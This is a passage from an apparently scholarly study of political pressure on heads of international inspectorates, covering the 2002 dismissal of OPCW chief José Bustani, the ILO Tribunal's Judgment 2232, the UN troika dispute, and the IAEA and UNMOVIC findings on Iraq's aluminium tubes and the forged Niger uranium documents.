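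The conference's power to dismiss Bustani was also disputed. In March, the OPCW's Legal Adviser had told the council that the convention contains no provision for ending a head's term early, and Bustani circulated this opinion in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002). The sponsors relied on the conference's general power to decide any matter within the scope of the convention. The members dismissed him, and the ILO Tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Three ambassadors put the immediate cost of ending the appointment at €217,335.

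### The threat to stop paying

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. By April it had paid half of its €12 million dues for 2002. According to Mills, Mahley told the American staff on 18 March that unless Bustani resigned, the United States would pay neither the other half nor its dues for 2003. It would also withhold its voluntary contributions and the money it owed for inspections of its own chemical weapons sites. He said that his government was prepared to "bring the Organization down", and that the convention would still bind its members if the secretariat disappeared.

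The summary is one person's informal record, but other evidence supports its main point. Bustani wrote on 2 April that the United States had threatened not to pay, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. Tregonning (2002), in *CWC Report*, found that the United States paid the rest of its annual dues on 15 May, soon after Bustani left, along with almost half of what it owed for inspections. That timing is consistent with a threat that was dropped once he was gone, though an American official had also presented faster payment as part of a promised effort to repair the organisation's finances.

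Bustani tried to persuade members that the threatened loss of funds was affordable. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he asked whether €6 million, or perhaps twice that if other governments joined in, was too much to pay for the organisation's independence. The missing half of the American dues was about 11% of what members owed for the year. But Mahley had threatened to withhold more than that, and he said that the other large payers, who with the United States supplied most of the budget, were ready to take similar action. The OPCW had already cut its inspections for lack of cash, so it could not easily risk the threat being carried out.

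The threat also helped to produce the "lack of confidence" that the motion cited. By Mahley's account, the European Union told Bustani on the morning of 18 March that he should resign for the good of the OPCW because the Americans would not back down. A government could agree that he should resign without believing any of the charges against him. In Hansard (2002), the British minister Ben Bradshaw defended his government's vote by citing the convention's long-term viability and the number of council members that had lost confidence in Bustani. He later told Parliament that the differences had centred on financial and administrative management, so fear for the budget was not Britain's only stated reason. Britain, the first state to co-sponsor the motion, named India among the countries that had lost confidence. The British MP Lynne Jones, in *US Unilateralism*, objected that India had abstained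 in March and had spoken strongly in Bustani's favour.

### The charge of mismanagement

Mahley set out the American case in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002). He accused Bustani of treating the council with disdain, refusing to consult, making arbitrary decisions about staff, and spending more than the organisation received. He said the council had struggled to get accurate information about the 2001 financial crisis. He declined to give specific examples, and some delegations reportedly booed him for it.

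In 2001 the OPCW carried out only 200 of 293 planned inspections, and at one stage it risked running out of money. Mahley conceded that the financial difficulties were not solely Bustani's fault. Bustani blamed budgets that were too small and members that paid late, including the United States, which he said still owed €1.6 million. He also blamed the way the OPCW budgeted. States with chemical weapons must reimburse it for inspections of their stockpiles and destruction plants, and the budget counted those payments as income in advance. In 2000 one such state did not destroy weapons on schedule, so the OPCW did not carry out the inspections or receive the reimbursements, which left a deficit.

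Bustani's reply on financial propriety was strong. Outside auditors had found no mismanagement, and Americans nominated by their government had always run the OPCW's finances and administration. The charge of low morale did more damage. Bustani admitted that morale was sometimes low, but attributed it to insecure funding, the lack of a pension fund and limits on how long staff could stay. He denied that staff were leaving in large numbers, and put turnover in 2001 at 8%. By then the ILO Tribunal had decided ten staff complaints, and the OPCW had lost six of them, at a cost of about $409,000. Some of these cases arose from decisions by the conference rather than by Bustani.

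Outside specialists divided the blame. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" and said the United States was partly responsible for the OPCW's condition. But he also thought the organisation's management and transparency needed much improvement, and that Bustani's fight to keep his job had done further harm. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian group concerned with disarmament treaties, reviewed the thirty American complaints. He traced about a quarter of them to the inadequate budget and found none that amounted to legal grounds for dismissal, such as corruption or defiance of the council's instructions.

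Events after Bustani left give some support to each side. He had predicted that the large contributors would not accept an increase of more than 10% for 2003, whoever was in charge, and that the OPCW would be short of staff as a result. The conference raised members' dues by 9.9% and left 33 posts vacant. But the council made more progress in September 2002 than it had for some time, and Tregonning reported goodwill towards Bustani's successor, who stressed transparency and dialogue. Together, these outcomes are roughly what one would expect if Bustani had been a divisive head of an underfunded organisation, though relief at the end of a damaging dispute could also explain the better mood.

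Some of the American anger concerned Bustani's deputy, the Australian John Gee. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove Gee. Mahley complained to the American staff that Bustani had moved some of Gee's responsibilities to a Russian official, Sergei Batsanov. Mahley feared that Batsanov was being groomed as the only alternative to Bustani from within the secretariat. Bustani replied that Gee still signed every inspection plan and chaired the committees on contracts and investment.

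Mahley then told the conference that on 5 April, the day Bustani wrote to foreign ministers about the independence of his office, the United States had received a private document proposing that an American "freely chosen by the United States" replace Gee if Washington dropped the special session. Mahley called this a violation of the convention's rules on hiring by merit. Bustani called the allegation slanderous. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), delivered the next day, he denied that he or his personal staff had known of any such document and said that the secretariat had not prepared it. The passages Mahley read out refer to Bustani in the third person and do not establish who wrote them. If the offer was genuine, it seriously weakens Bustani's claim to have treated all members alike. It would also show how threatening a head's job can lead to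 bargaining over other senior posts.

### Iraq and other possible motives

Bustani's supporters attributed his removal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have obliged it to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. UN inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. His supporters argued that if OPCW inspectors had gone in and found nothing, the United States would have lost part of its case for invading. In March 2002, a State Department official dismissed this explanation as "silly" and a product of Bustani's "inflated ego", and added that there had been no need to bring up Iraq.

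In a paper of 1 March, the United States itself raised Iraq, complaining that Bustani had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN bodies responsible for Iraq despite members' objections, and that he was trying to impose the OPCW and the convention's "limitations" on a matter for the Security Council. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman whether the campaign against Bustani had anything to do with Iraq, the spokesman talked about good management and did not answer directly. Iraq was therefore one of the American grievances, but it is unclear how much it mattered.

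The complaint also has a more innocent explanation. The Security Council had given UNMOVIC its own powers to inspect Iraq, and a government that wanted tough inspections could reasonably object to a rival scheme under a treaty with more limits. Bustani answered that he had only advised the Council, which was free to ignore him, and that a 1991 Council resolution had called on Iraq to join the convention. He had suggested OPCW involvement as a way out of the impasse over inspections, but he was probably not close to succeeding, since Iraq was still only an observer when the conference met in October 2002.

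On the day of the vote, John Bolton, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in Moscow that the OPCW had faced a shortage of money and a "real crisis in confidence" in its leadership. In June 2005, while the US Senate was considering his nomination as ambassador to the UN, the Associated Press reported that he had flown to Europe in 2002 to demand Bustani's resignation. A former deputy of Bolton's told the agency that Bolton felt Bustani had to go, particularly because he was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. This is the most direct evidence that Iraq was a motive, because it comes from a colleague of Bolton's rather than from Bustani. But the deputy was recalling one official's reasons three years later, during the dispute over that official's nomination, and those reasons do not explain why 47 other governments voted the same way.

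In his speech to the special session, Bustani listed his initiative on Iraq as only one of several for which he was being blamed. Others included an offer of OPCW expertise against terrorism and a proposal for wider scrutiny of how Russia used foreign aid to destroy its chemical weapons. He spent longer on his insistence that inspectors should have the same access in every country. He said that one member state, which he did not name, had tried early in his tenure to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He told a Brazilian newspaper that Americans were not used to inspections in their companies.

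The United States, in turn, accused Bustani in a paper of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him about money and verification. He replied that he could not choose the sites and that an inspection plan needed four signatures, including those of his deputy and two directors. He said the United States had received many industry inspections in 2001 because it had declared its chemical industry three years late. For an inspectorate, this dispute matters as much as the one over Iraq because it concerned whether the largest financial contributor would be inspected on the same terms as every other state.

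Most of these complaints were about Bustani's readiness to act without the consent of the members that paid the most. The day after the vote, Mahley said his government wanted an energetic and creative head who would consult the important delegations and not "push the boundaries" or "free-lance on controversial issues" (*Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, 2002). By that standard, the approaches to Iraq, the reshuffling of Gee's duties and the disputes over inspections were all the same offence. Iraq probably made the campaign more urgent for some officials in Washington, but the evidence does not show that Bustani would otherwise have kept his job.

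An inquiry might have separated the management failures from the political objections. Bustani had offered to be investigated by any independent body, which the UN Secretary-General could have helped to arrange. The United States told the council it was unwilling to accept the offer, and the members dismissed him before anyone impartial had examined the charges.

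## What the law protects

The founding treaties of the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW use almost identical words to forbid governments from pressuring the officials who run these organisations. But when the OPCW's members dismissed Bustani, their treaty had no rule on whether or how they could. He took the organisation to an international labour court, which ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. The ruling protects the head of an inspectorate from dismissal without a hearing, but does very little about the state behind the dismissal.

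### The clauses on independence

The IAEA statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention closely follow the wording of Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. The article's first paragraph forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, or to do anything that might reflect on their position as international officials. The second paragraph commits every member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to try to influence their work.

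| | UN Charter, Article 100 | IAEA statute, Article VII | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials may not take instructions from | Any government or other outside authority | Any source outside the agency | Any government or other outside source |
| The head answers to | The organisation only | The Board, which has authority and control over the head | The conference and the council only |
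| Member states may not | Seek to influence officials in their duties | The same | The same |
| Rule on dismissing the head | None in this article | None specific to the head; the Board makes the rules for dismissing staff | None |

A state breaches its obligation by trying to influence an official, even if it fails. Read literally, the clause would outlaw much of ordinary diplomacy, since ambassadors in Vienna and The Hague spend a good part of their time trying to persuade the heads of international organizations. None of the three texts defines when persuasion becomes improper or sets a penalty for it.

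The ban covers only instructions from outside the organisation, so a government that wants a head dismissed can ask the other members to agree. If they do, the dismissal is the organisation's own decision. Such a dismissal is easier to justify at the IAEA than at the OPCW because the IAEA's Board has control over the head. But even at the IAEA, it is unclear whether the Board's rules for dismissing staff could apply to the head, because the statute names "the Director General and the staff" separately.

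Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, traced the history of these clauses in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). The treaty that created the League of Nations did not mention the independence of its staff, and an early plan called for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, built an international staff instead, and its regulations barred officials from taking instructions from governments. The conduct of the German and Italian fascists then showed that governments could wear down the loyalty of their own nationals. The drafters of the Charter therefore placed a duty on governments as well. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the article, and the San Francisco conference accepted it unanimously. The conference also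 rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because it thought so short a term might impair his independence.

American authorities tested the article in 1952 and 1953, when they investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN's staff. The Secretary-General agreed to consider information from governments, but he held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence the government would not show him, would amount to taking instructions. According to Hammarskjöld, the United States accepted this principle in the procedures it set up. The principle protects staff because the head can refuse to dismiss them when a government wants them out, but the head has no superior who can do the same for him or her, only the member states.

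### Khrushchev's three heads

In his *Address to the UN General Assembly* (1960), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western military bloc, the socialist states and the neutral states. UN troops were then in the Congo, and Moscow accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, of using them to help the colonial powers. *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, an Associated Press report in Papers Past, described the plan as giving each of the three a veto. Any bloc could then have stopped the secretariat from carrying out a decision the members had already taken.

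On 3 October 1960 Khrushchev called on Hammarskjöld to resign. Hammarskjöld answered the same afternoon, in the speech published as *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov* (1960). The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not elect another single Secretary-General, so his resignation would have left the UN without a working executive. "It is very easy to bow to the wish of a big Power," he said. He argued that all members except the great powers needed the UN for their protection, and said he would serve out his term for as long as those members wished.

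Bustani gave much the same reason for staying in 2002. But Hammarskjöld had the political support he was appealing to, and Bustani turned out to lack it. A head whom most members support hardly needs legal protection.

In his Oxford lecture, Hammarskjöld responded to a remark that the American columnist Walter Lippmann had attributed to Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. He conceded that officials have sympathies and ideals, but argued that they owe it to the organisation to keep these from influencing their actions, as judges must. When members give vague orders, an official can rely on their earlier decisions, the Charter and settled law, and can consult governments in private. If respect for law and truth still brought an official into conflict with a government, Hammarskjöld considered the conflict evidence of neutrality.

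This is a good answer to the claim that impartial service is impossible. It is less useful to a government deciding whether a particular official is impartial, because a biased inspectorate head would also call every quarrel proof of integrity.

The Soviet Union extended the three-head idea to arms inspection. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, it had agreed that a single, impartial administrator would run the inspectorate. According to the US State Department, the Soviet negotiator proposed on 21 March 1961 to replace the administrator with a council of three, representing the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries, which could act only by agreement. American negotiators did not know why, but in the State Department's *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24* they listed several possible reasons, including Moscow's discomfort at having accepted a single administrator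 while opposing a single Secretary-General.

The Americans replied that they had already offered the Soviet Union parity on the control commission, the body of states that would oversee the administrator, and that this protected its interests. The British government took a similar position. The minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that "impartial servants of an international organisation" should carry out the commission's decisions, because representatives of rival interests could not do so quickly and effectively (Hansard, 1961). The IAEA and the OPCW now work this way, with rival states on the council and a single head in charge of the inspectors.

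Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna that the three-head principle was "not negotiable", according to TIME's *The Three Horses*. The Soviet Union held to it for only a few more months. Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in September 1961, and by early October the Soviet Union was offering to accept one temporary head with three deputies, who would have no veto. The head would have had to seek agreement with the deputies on major questions, and American delegates suspected this might later turn into a veto. TIME reported that the United States would accept five assistants but would not accept a duty for the head to consult them.

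The members chose U Thant of Burma that November. The United Nations' *U Thant* describes how the Soviet Union then asked the Security Council to settle the number and even the names of his senior officials. Thant refused to let any government dictate to him. When France pressed him to take its candidate as his chief of staff, he replied that France was free to veto his own appointment. The Soviet Union eventually dropped its demands. Thant appointed eight principal advisers from different parts of the world, met them every month or so, and let the meetings lapse within a year.

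The office thus survived intact, but Moscow gained a Secretary-General from a non-Western country in Thant. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had said that Moscow would not insist on three heads if the next Secretary-General came from such a country.

### Judgment 2232

International organisations have immunity in national courts, so their employees generally cannot sue them there. Most organisations therefore give their staff access to a special tribunal, whose rulings are final and binding, as Rishi Gulati explains in *International Administrative Justice* (2025). The ILO Tribunal in Geneva is the oldest still operating. It hears complaints against any organisation that has accepted its jurisdiction. The OPCW accepted it in July 1997, in a letter from Bustani, then its Director-General.

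Bustani filed his complaint with the ILO Administrative Tribunal on 19 July 2002, 88 days after his dismissal and within the 90-day limit. The OPCW, soon led by Pfirter, defended the members' decision and argued that the Tribunal should not hear the case. The Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* addresses the OPCW's objections one by one.

The Tribunal's judges held that Bustani, as head of the OPCW, was an international civil servant with a right to be heard. He led the secretariat as its foremost official and drew his benefits under the same regulations as other senior staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention also places the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff under the same duty to refuse outside instructions. The OPCW had first argued that a head is not a member of staff, because its staff regulations placed staff under the Director-General's authority and its staff rules applied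 to people the Director-General had appointed. Bustani's contract also did not mention the Tribunal, whereas UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, had added a clause that did so to its own head's contract in 1999. That clause had removed a doubt, but its absence from other contracts did not prove that heads had no recourse.

The OPCW also argued that no labour court could review the vote, because it was a political act of the organisation's highest body. It relied on an earlier ruling in which the Tribunal had declined to examine a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's legislative conference. The judges distinguished between making general rules and ending one person's appointment. They held that ending an appointment early is an administrative decision, whichever body takes it and "even if it is based on political considerations".

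Staff must normally go through an internal appeals council before they reach the Tribunal. Bustani would have had to appeal the conference's decision to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for a final answer from his successor. Both sides accepted that this made no sense, and the judges let him go directly to the Tribunal.

The judges ruled for Bustani, but on the merits they accepted part of the OPCW's case. They found that the special session had met the procedural rules and that the conference had broad powers over anything within the convention's scope. Bustani had argued that, because the treaty did not provide for dismissal, members could not remove a head during his term unless he had committed something close to a crime. The judges did not go that far, but they objected that the members' stated reasons were "extremely vague" and that members had claimed a freedom to dismiss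 that no appointing body can have.

In the central passage, the judges wrote that the independence of international civil servants is an essential guarantee for both the organisations and the officials, and that a limited term of office helps protect the independence of heads. If the members could end the term at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The judges called such discretion an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organisations work.

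The judges left room for dismissal in exceptional cases of grave misconduct. Because such a dismissal is a punishment, the organisation would have to follow due process and let the head present an effective defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges in front of the conference, but the conference was also deciding whether to dismiss him, and its members included his accusers. The judges found that he had no procedural guarantee. They did not define grave misconduct or name a body that could hear such a case.

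The judges also left undecided one of Bustani's main claims, that the conference had misused its authority by giving in to an American threat to withhold money. They had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, so they never ruled on whether the United States had broken its promise not to influence the head. They wrote only that the conference had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States. Ana Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, treats this as a finding of the Tribunal, though it carries no legal consequence for the United States.

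Had the Tribunal ruled on that claim, it might well have rejected it. The Tribunal requires a complainant to prove an improper motive. In *Proving abuse of authority* (2026), the lawyers Héloïse Bajer-Pellet and Eloïse Villaz list 17 of its recent judgments on such claims, and the claim succeeded in only three. Bustani would have had to prove the motives of a conference in which 48 governments had voted against him for reasons of their own.

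### The remedy

The Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani what he would have earned until 12 May 2005, when his second term would have ended, excluding his representation allowance and minus anything he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give back to the OPCW for technical assistance to developing countries.

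€50,000 is a large award by the Tribunal's standards. Bajer-Pellet and Villaz say that awards for moral damages are usually up to €10,000, but they describe a case in which a World Health Organization employee received €70,000, partly because her managers had announced the abolition of her post in front of other people. These amounts suit injuries to individual employees and do not account for the loss to an organisation whose head has been forced out.

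Bustani did not ask for his job back. Reinstating him would have been awkward for the judges because, although his term still had 22 months to run, Pfirter had held the post for about a year and the convention provides for only one Director-General. Setting the dismissal aside did not remove Pfirter or reverse anything that he or the members had done in the meantime.

### Should a labour court review the members' choice?

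The main scholarly objection is that the judges treated the head of an inspectorate too much like any other employee. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that a chief administrative officer is both an employee and a "constitutional" part of the organisation with major responsibilities of its own. It finds that the Tribunal treated Bustani as an employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered the wider role.

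Those who raise this objection could add that when most members have stopped trusting the person who leads their inspectors, the problem is political and damages will not solve it. On this view, three judges who specialise in staff disputes are not obviously qualified to judge whether an arms-control body can function under its present leader.

In 1939 the League of Nations changed its staff rules to save money, cutting the notice period and paying severance in instalments to staff who refused to leave on other terms. Thirteen of them sued and won before the League's tribunal in 1946. Morgan-Foster (2026), in *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service*, recounts that the League's assembly then adopted a report concluding that no tribunal could question its legislative acts, and never paid the awards. In 1954 the International Court of Justice took a different view,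 advising that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to honour the awards of the UN's staff tribunal. According to Morgan-Foster, nobody has since seriously questioned the power of such tribunals to bind their organisations.

The ruling takes very little away from member states, which is the best reply to its critics. States may still choose whom they like, issue guidelines to the secretariat, decline to reappoint the head, and dismiss a head for grave misconduct after a fair hearing. They lose only the power to end a fixed term early without proven grounds, which they had already given up when they agreed to the term. The head's wider role also strengthens the case for review. Removing a clerk under political pressure harms mainly the clerk, but removing the head of an inspectorate that way gives every state that relies on its reports reason to doubt the next one.

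The reply works less well for a head who is honest but bad at the job. The judges mentioned only grave misconduct as a possible exception, so members might otherwise have to wait up to four years for the term to end. Most of the American charges against Bustani alleged lesser failings, concerning money, morale and a failure to consult. Even if an impartial inquiry had upheld all of them, the Tribunal might not have accepted them as grounds for dismissal. Members could solve this problem by agreeing in advance, in the treaty or the head's contract, on what counts as serious failure and who will judge it. The OPCW's members have not put such a procedure in their treaty.

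### Where the protection stops

The judgment came almost 15 months after the vote and left in place the change of leadership the United States had wanted. Any future dismissal would probably follow the same course, because the Tribunal acts on complaints after the event. A state in a hurry, perhaps because an inspection report is due, can accept losing the case later.

The wrong party also pays. The Tribunal has jurisdiction only over organisations, so the defendant was the OPCW and not the United States, which had led the campaign against Bustani. If the OPCW paid from its regular budget, the United States contributed 22% of the €55,000 in moral damages and costs, or about €12,000. Brazil, China and the other states that had voted to keep Bustani helped to pay the rest.

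In theory, the members themselves could have enforced the convention against the United States. Article VIII requires the conference to take the measures needed to "redress and remedy any situation which contravenes" the treaty, and that would cover a breach of the ban on influencing officials. But a contested decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the United States had just won 87% in the dismissal vote. A state with enough support to dismiss a head will usually have enough to block a censure for doing so.

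The law on access to a court has since moved in favour of dismissed officials. The OPCW had told the Tribunal that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights had already held that, when a national court grants an organisation immunity, it matters whether staff have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. Applying this test, France's Court of Cassation refused immunity to the African Development Bank in 2005 because the bank had no internal mechanism for staff disputes. Belgium's Court of Cassation refused it to the Western European Union in 2009 because the union's appeals commission was not independent enough. Gulati reports that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty with 174 parties, adopted similar reasoning in 2024. Lawyers still disagree about which alternatives are good enough.

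The Netherlands and Austria, which host the OPCW and the IAEA, are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. An inspectorate there that denied its head access to any tribunal would therefore risk being sued in the local courts. Even then, a national court, like the ILO Tribunal, could order the organisation to pay but could hardly make member states work with someone they had voted out.

Bustani won because the member states had promised him a four-year term and ended it after less than a year. A head whose term has run out has no such promise to enforce, and the judgment does not restrict states' reasons for voting against reappointment. A government that dislikes a head's findings can lawfully wait for the term to end and then campaign for someone else.

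## Blix, ElBaradei and the case for war in Iraq

In early 2003 the United States was dissatisfied with the heads of two inspectorates and planned to invade Iraq before either man's term ended. Blix's UNMOVIC was looking for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and ElBaradei's IAEA was looking for a nuclear programme. Their inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 under Security Council resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and demanded that it cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively.

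In an October 2002 estimate, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb within the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons, some made in mobile plants, and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that later examined how the agencies had reached these conclusions, found in its *Case Study* (2005) that all of them were wrong and that the agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles.

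Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspectors for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023) that in November 2002 senior UN officials tended to believe the American allegations, and some were sure they would find proof. By early January ElBaradei was telling him there was "no smoking gun".

### Three briefings to the Council

Blix's report of 27 January 2003, *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), helped Washington more than any of his others. He said Iraq appeared not to have come to a "genuine acceptance" of disarmament, "not even today". It had cooperated rather well on process, meaning access to sites, but poorly on substance, meaning evidence about weapons. Blix reported that an Iraqi air force document suggested Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He also reported that Iraq had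 left a table showing imports of material for growing bacteria out of its latest declaration and had renumbered the pages. The material was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

Iraq's ambassador replied that his country had cooperated actively and that "we open all doors", according to the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. Blix had already told the Council that opening doors was not enough. On 5 February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, quoted Blix's remark about "genuine acceptance" at the start of his presentation to the Council.

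ElBaradei's report on 27 January was much less useful to the United States. He had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for a few more months, which he said "could help us avoid a war". The next day President Bush cited the aluminium tubes and the reported search for African uranium in his State of the Union address.

On 14 February 2003 Blix was more sceptical of the American case. Powell had shown satellite pictures of what analysts took to be decontamination trucks at a munitions depot, as a sign that Iraq was clearing out banned weapons before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two pictures were taken weeks apart and that the movement could have been routine. Explaining what he meant by "unaccounted for", he warned members not to "jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed, but said he could not exclude it (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security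 Council, 14 February 2003*).

By 7 March Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which UNMOVIC's experts had found could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council, according to the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*. He called Iraq's recent initiatives active, or even "proactive", but said that after three or four months they could not count as immediate. He said verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years.

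Governments that favoured war could point out that Iraq had failed one of the three tests in resolution 1441, while those that opposed it could say that inspections were working and needed only a few more months.

| American or British claim | Inspectors' position by 7 March 2003 | What investigators found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges | Not likely | The tubes were best explained by rocket production |
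| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | No indication of any attempt since 1990; the Niger documents were not authentic | No evidence of a search abroad after 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants | No evidence in several inspections | No evidence of a mobile programme |
| Iraq probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons | No stockpile found; about 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for | No substantial stockpile |
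| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN limit | Confirmed; 34 destroyed | Confirmed |

### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a tube, called a rotor, fast enough to separate the lighter atoms needed for a bomb from the heavier ones. Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, which Bush and his officials widely described as key centrifuge parts (Albright, 2003). Iraq said it wanted them for artillery rockets.

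The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency argued that the alloy, the price and the very tight manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket needed. The WMD Commission refuted these arguments. At least fourteen countries had made rockets from the same alloy, 7075-T6. Iraq had used it in its own 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and had told the IAEA so in 1996. The tubes exactly matched those in the Nasser 81, including wall thickness. Iraq had paid up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted the US Department of Energy $19.27 for a version without the tight tolerances.

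The tubes were narrow and thick-walled for rotors. A centrifuge built with them would have had only a quarter or a fifth of the capacity of the prototype Iraq built before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for ten times that number. According to the Department of Energy, no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to modify the tubes substantially, which would have defeated the purpose of ordering them to such exact dimensions.

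The tolerances were odd for a rocket, and on 14 February ElBaradei told the Council that his staff were still considering whether the tubes were for centrifuges and had asked Iraq to explain the specifications. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. The IAEA worked out from these and from interviews that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and each committee that reviewed it changed the specifications again. A team of centrifuge specialists also judged that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment.

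The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reached the same conclusion with much better access. Engineers told the group that they had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, partly because a demanding superior wanted quick results. Some evidence fitted the group's conclusion less well, because the rocket programme had used cruder tubes in the past and accepted lower-quality ones made in Iraq in the months before the war. The group attributed these inconsistencies mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. ElBaradei had said a link to centrifuges was "not likely", which left about the right amount of room for doubt.

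Like his experts, specialists at the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for rockets. But the Department of Energy joined the majority in saying that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, on evidence that the commission called "gossamer". Its analyst admitted to the commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war, though he denied that anyone had applied political pressure, and the commission found no such pressure on any agency. One of the clearest benefits of an outside inspectorate in this episode was that ElBaradei could state a conclusion that an American department with similar expertise was reluctant to draw.

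The CIA also rejected a simple check in September 2002, when an officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that the Nasser 81 copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It treated Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as a cover story, so it counted evidence for rockets as evidence of deception. Powell repeated the centrifuge claim on 7 March 2003, after ElBaradei had rejected it in the same meeting, according to Democracy Now! (2003).

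### The Niger documents

The British government made the uranium claim public on 24 September 2002, in a dossier saying that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". A foreign intelligence service had reported to American agencies that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore.

The IAEA asked for the evidence soon after the dossier appeared. Hersh (2003) reports in *Who Lied to Whom?* that the United States handed over the documents only after months of pleading, while Charbonneau puts the delay at weeks. ElBaradei told the Council on 14 February that he had recently received more information about uranium, probably a reference to these documents. Jacques Baute, the French scientist who led the IAEA's Iraq team, needed only a few hours to see that the documents were fakes.

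The IAEA team had about half a dozen letters and other communications, many on the letterhead of Niger's government. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger, and checked the names, dates and laws cited in the documents. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, had an obviously false signature. The uranium agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The documents also had misspellings, wrong titles and irregular stamps. A senior IAEA official told the journalist Seymour Hersh that anyone with Google could have spotted some of the errors.

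The deal itself was implausible because a French company controlled Niger's two uranium mines and had already sold their entire output to power companies in France, Japan and Spain. ElBaradei's staff questioned the governments of Niger and Iraq, which both denied the sale. Outside experts agreed that the documents were not authentic.

The United States could have found this out earlier. An Italian journalist had given the papers to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau quickly raised serious doubts about them. The CIA's analysts did not obtain copies for months, and had still not checked them when they helped to clear Bush's January address. An American official who had reviewed the papers told the Washington Post that "we fell for it".

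ElBaradei's finding was narrower than many later accounts suggest. In the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), he called the documents "forged" and the allegations based on them unfounded, but added that this did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Britain said it had not seen the forged documents until 2003, according to The Independent, so it could maintain that its own claim rested on other intelligence. A former prime minister of Niger had also told an American envoy that he met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected it wanted to discuss yellowcake, though he let the subject drop. The Iraq Survey Group later found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman. Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down, citing sanctions.

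### Pressure on the inspectors

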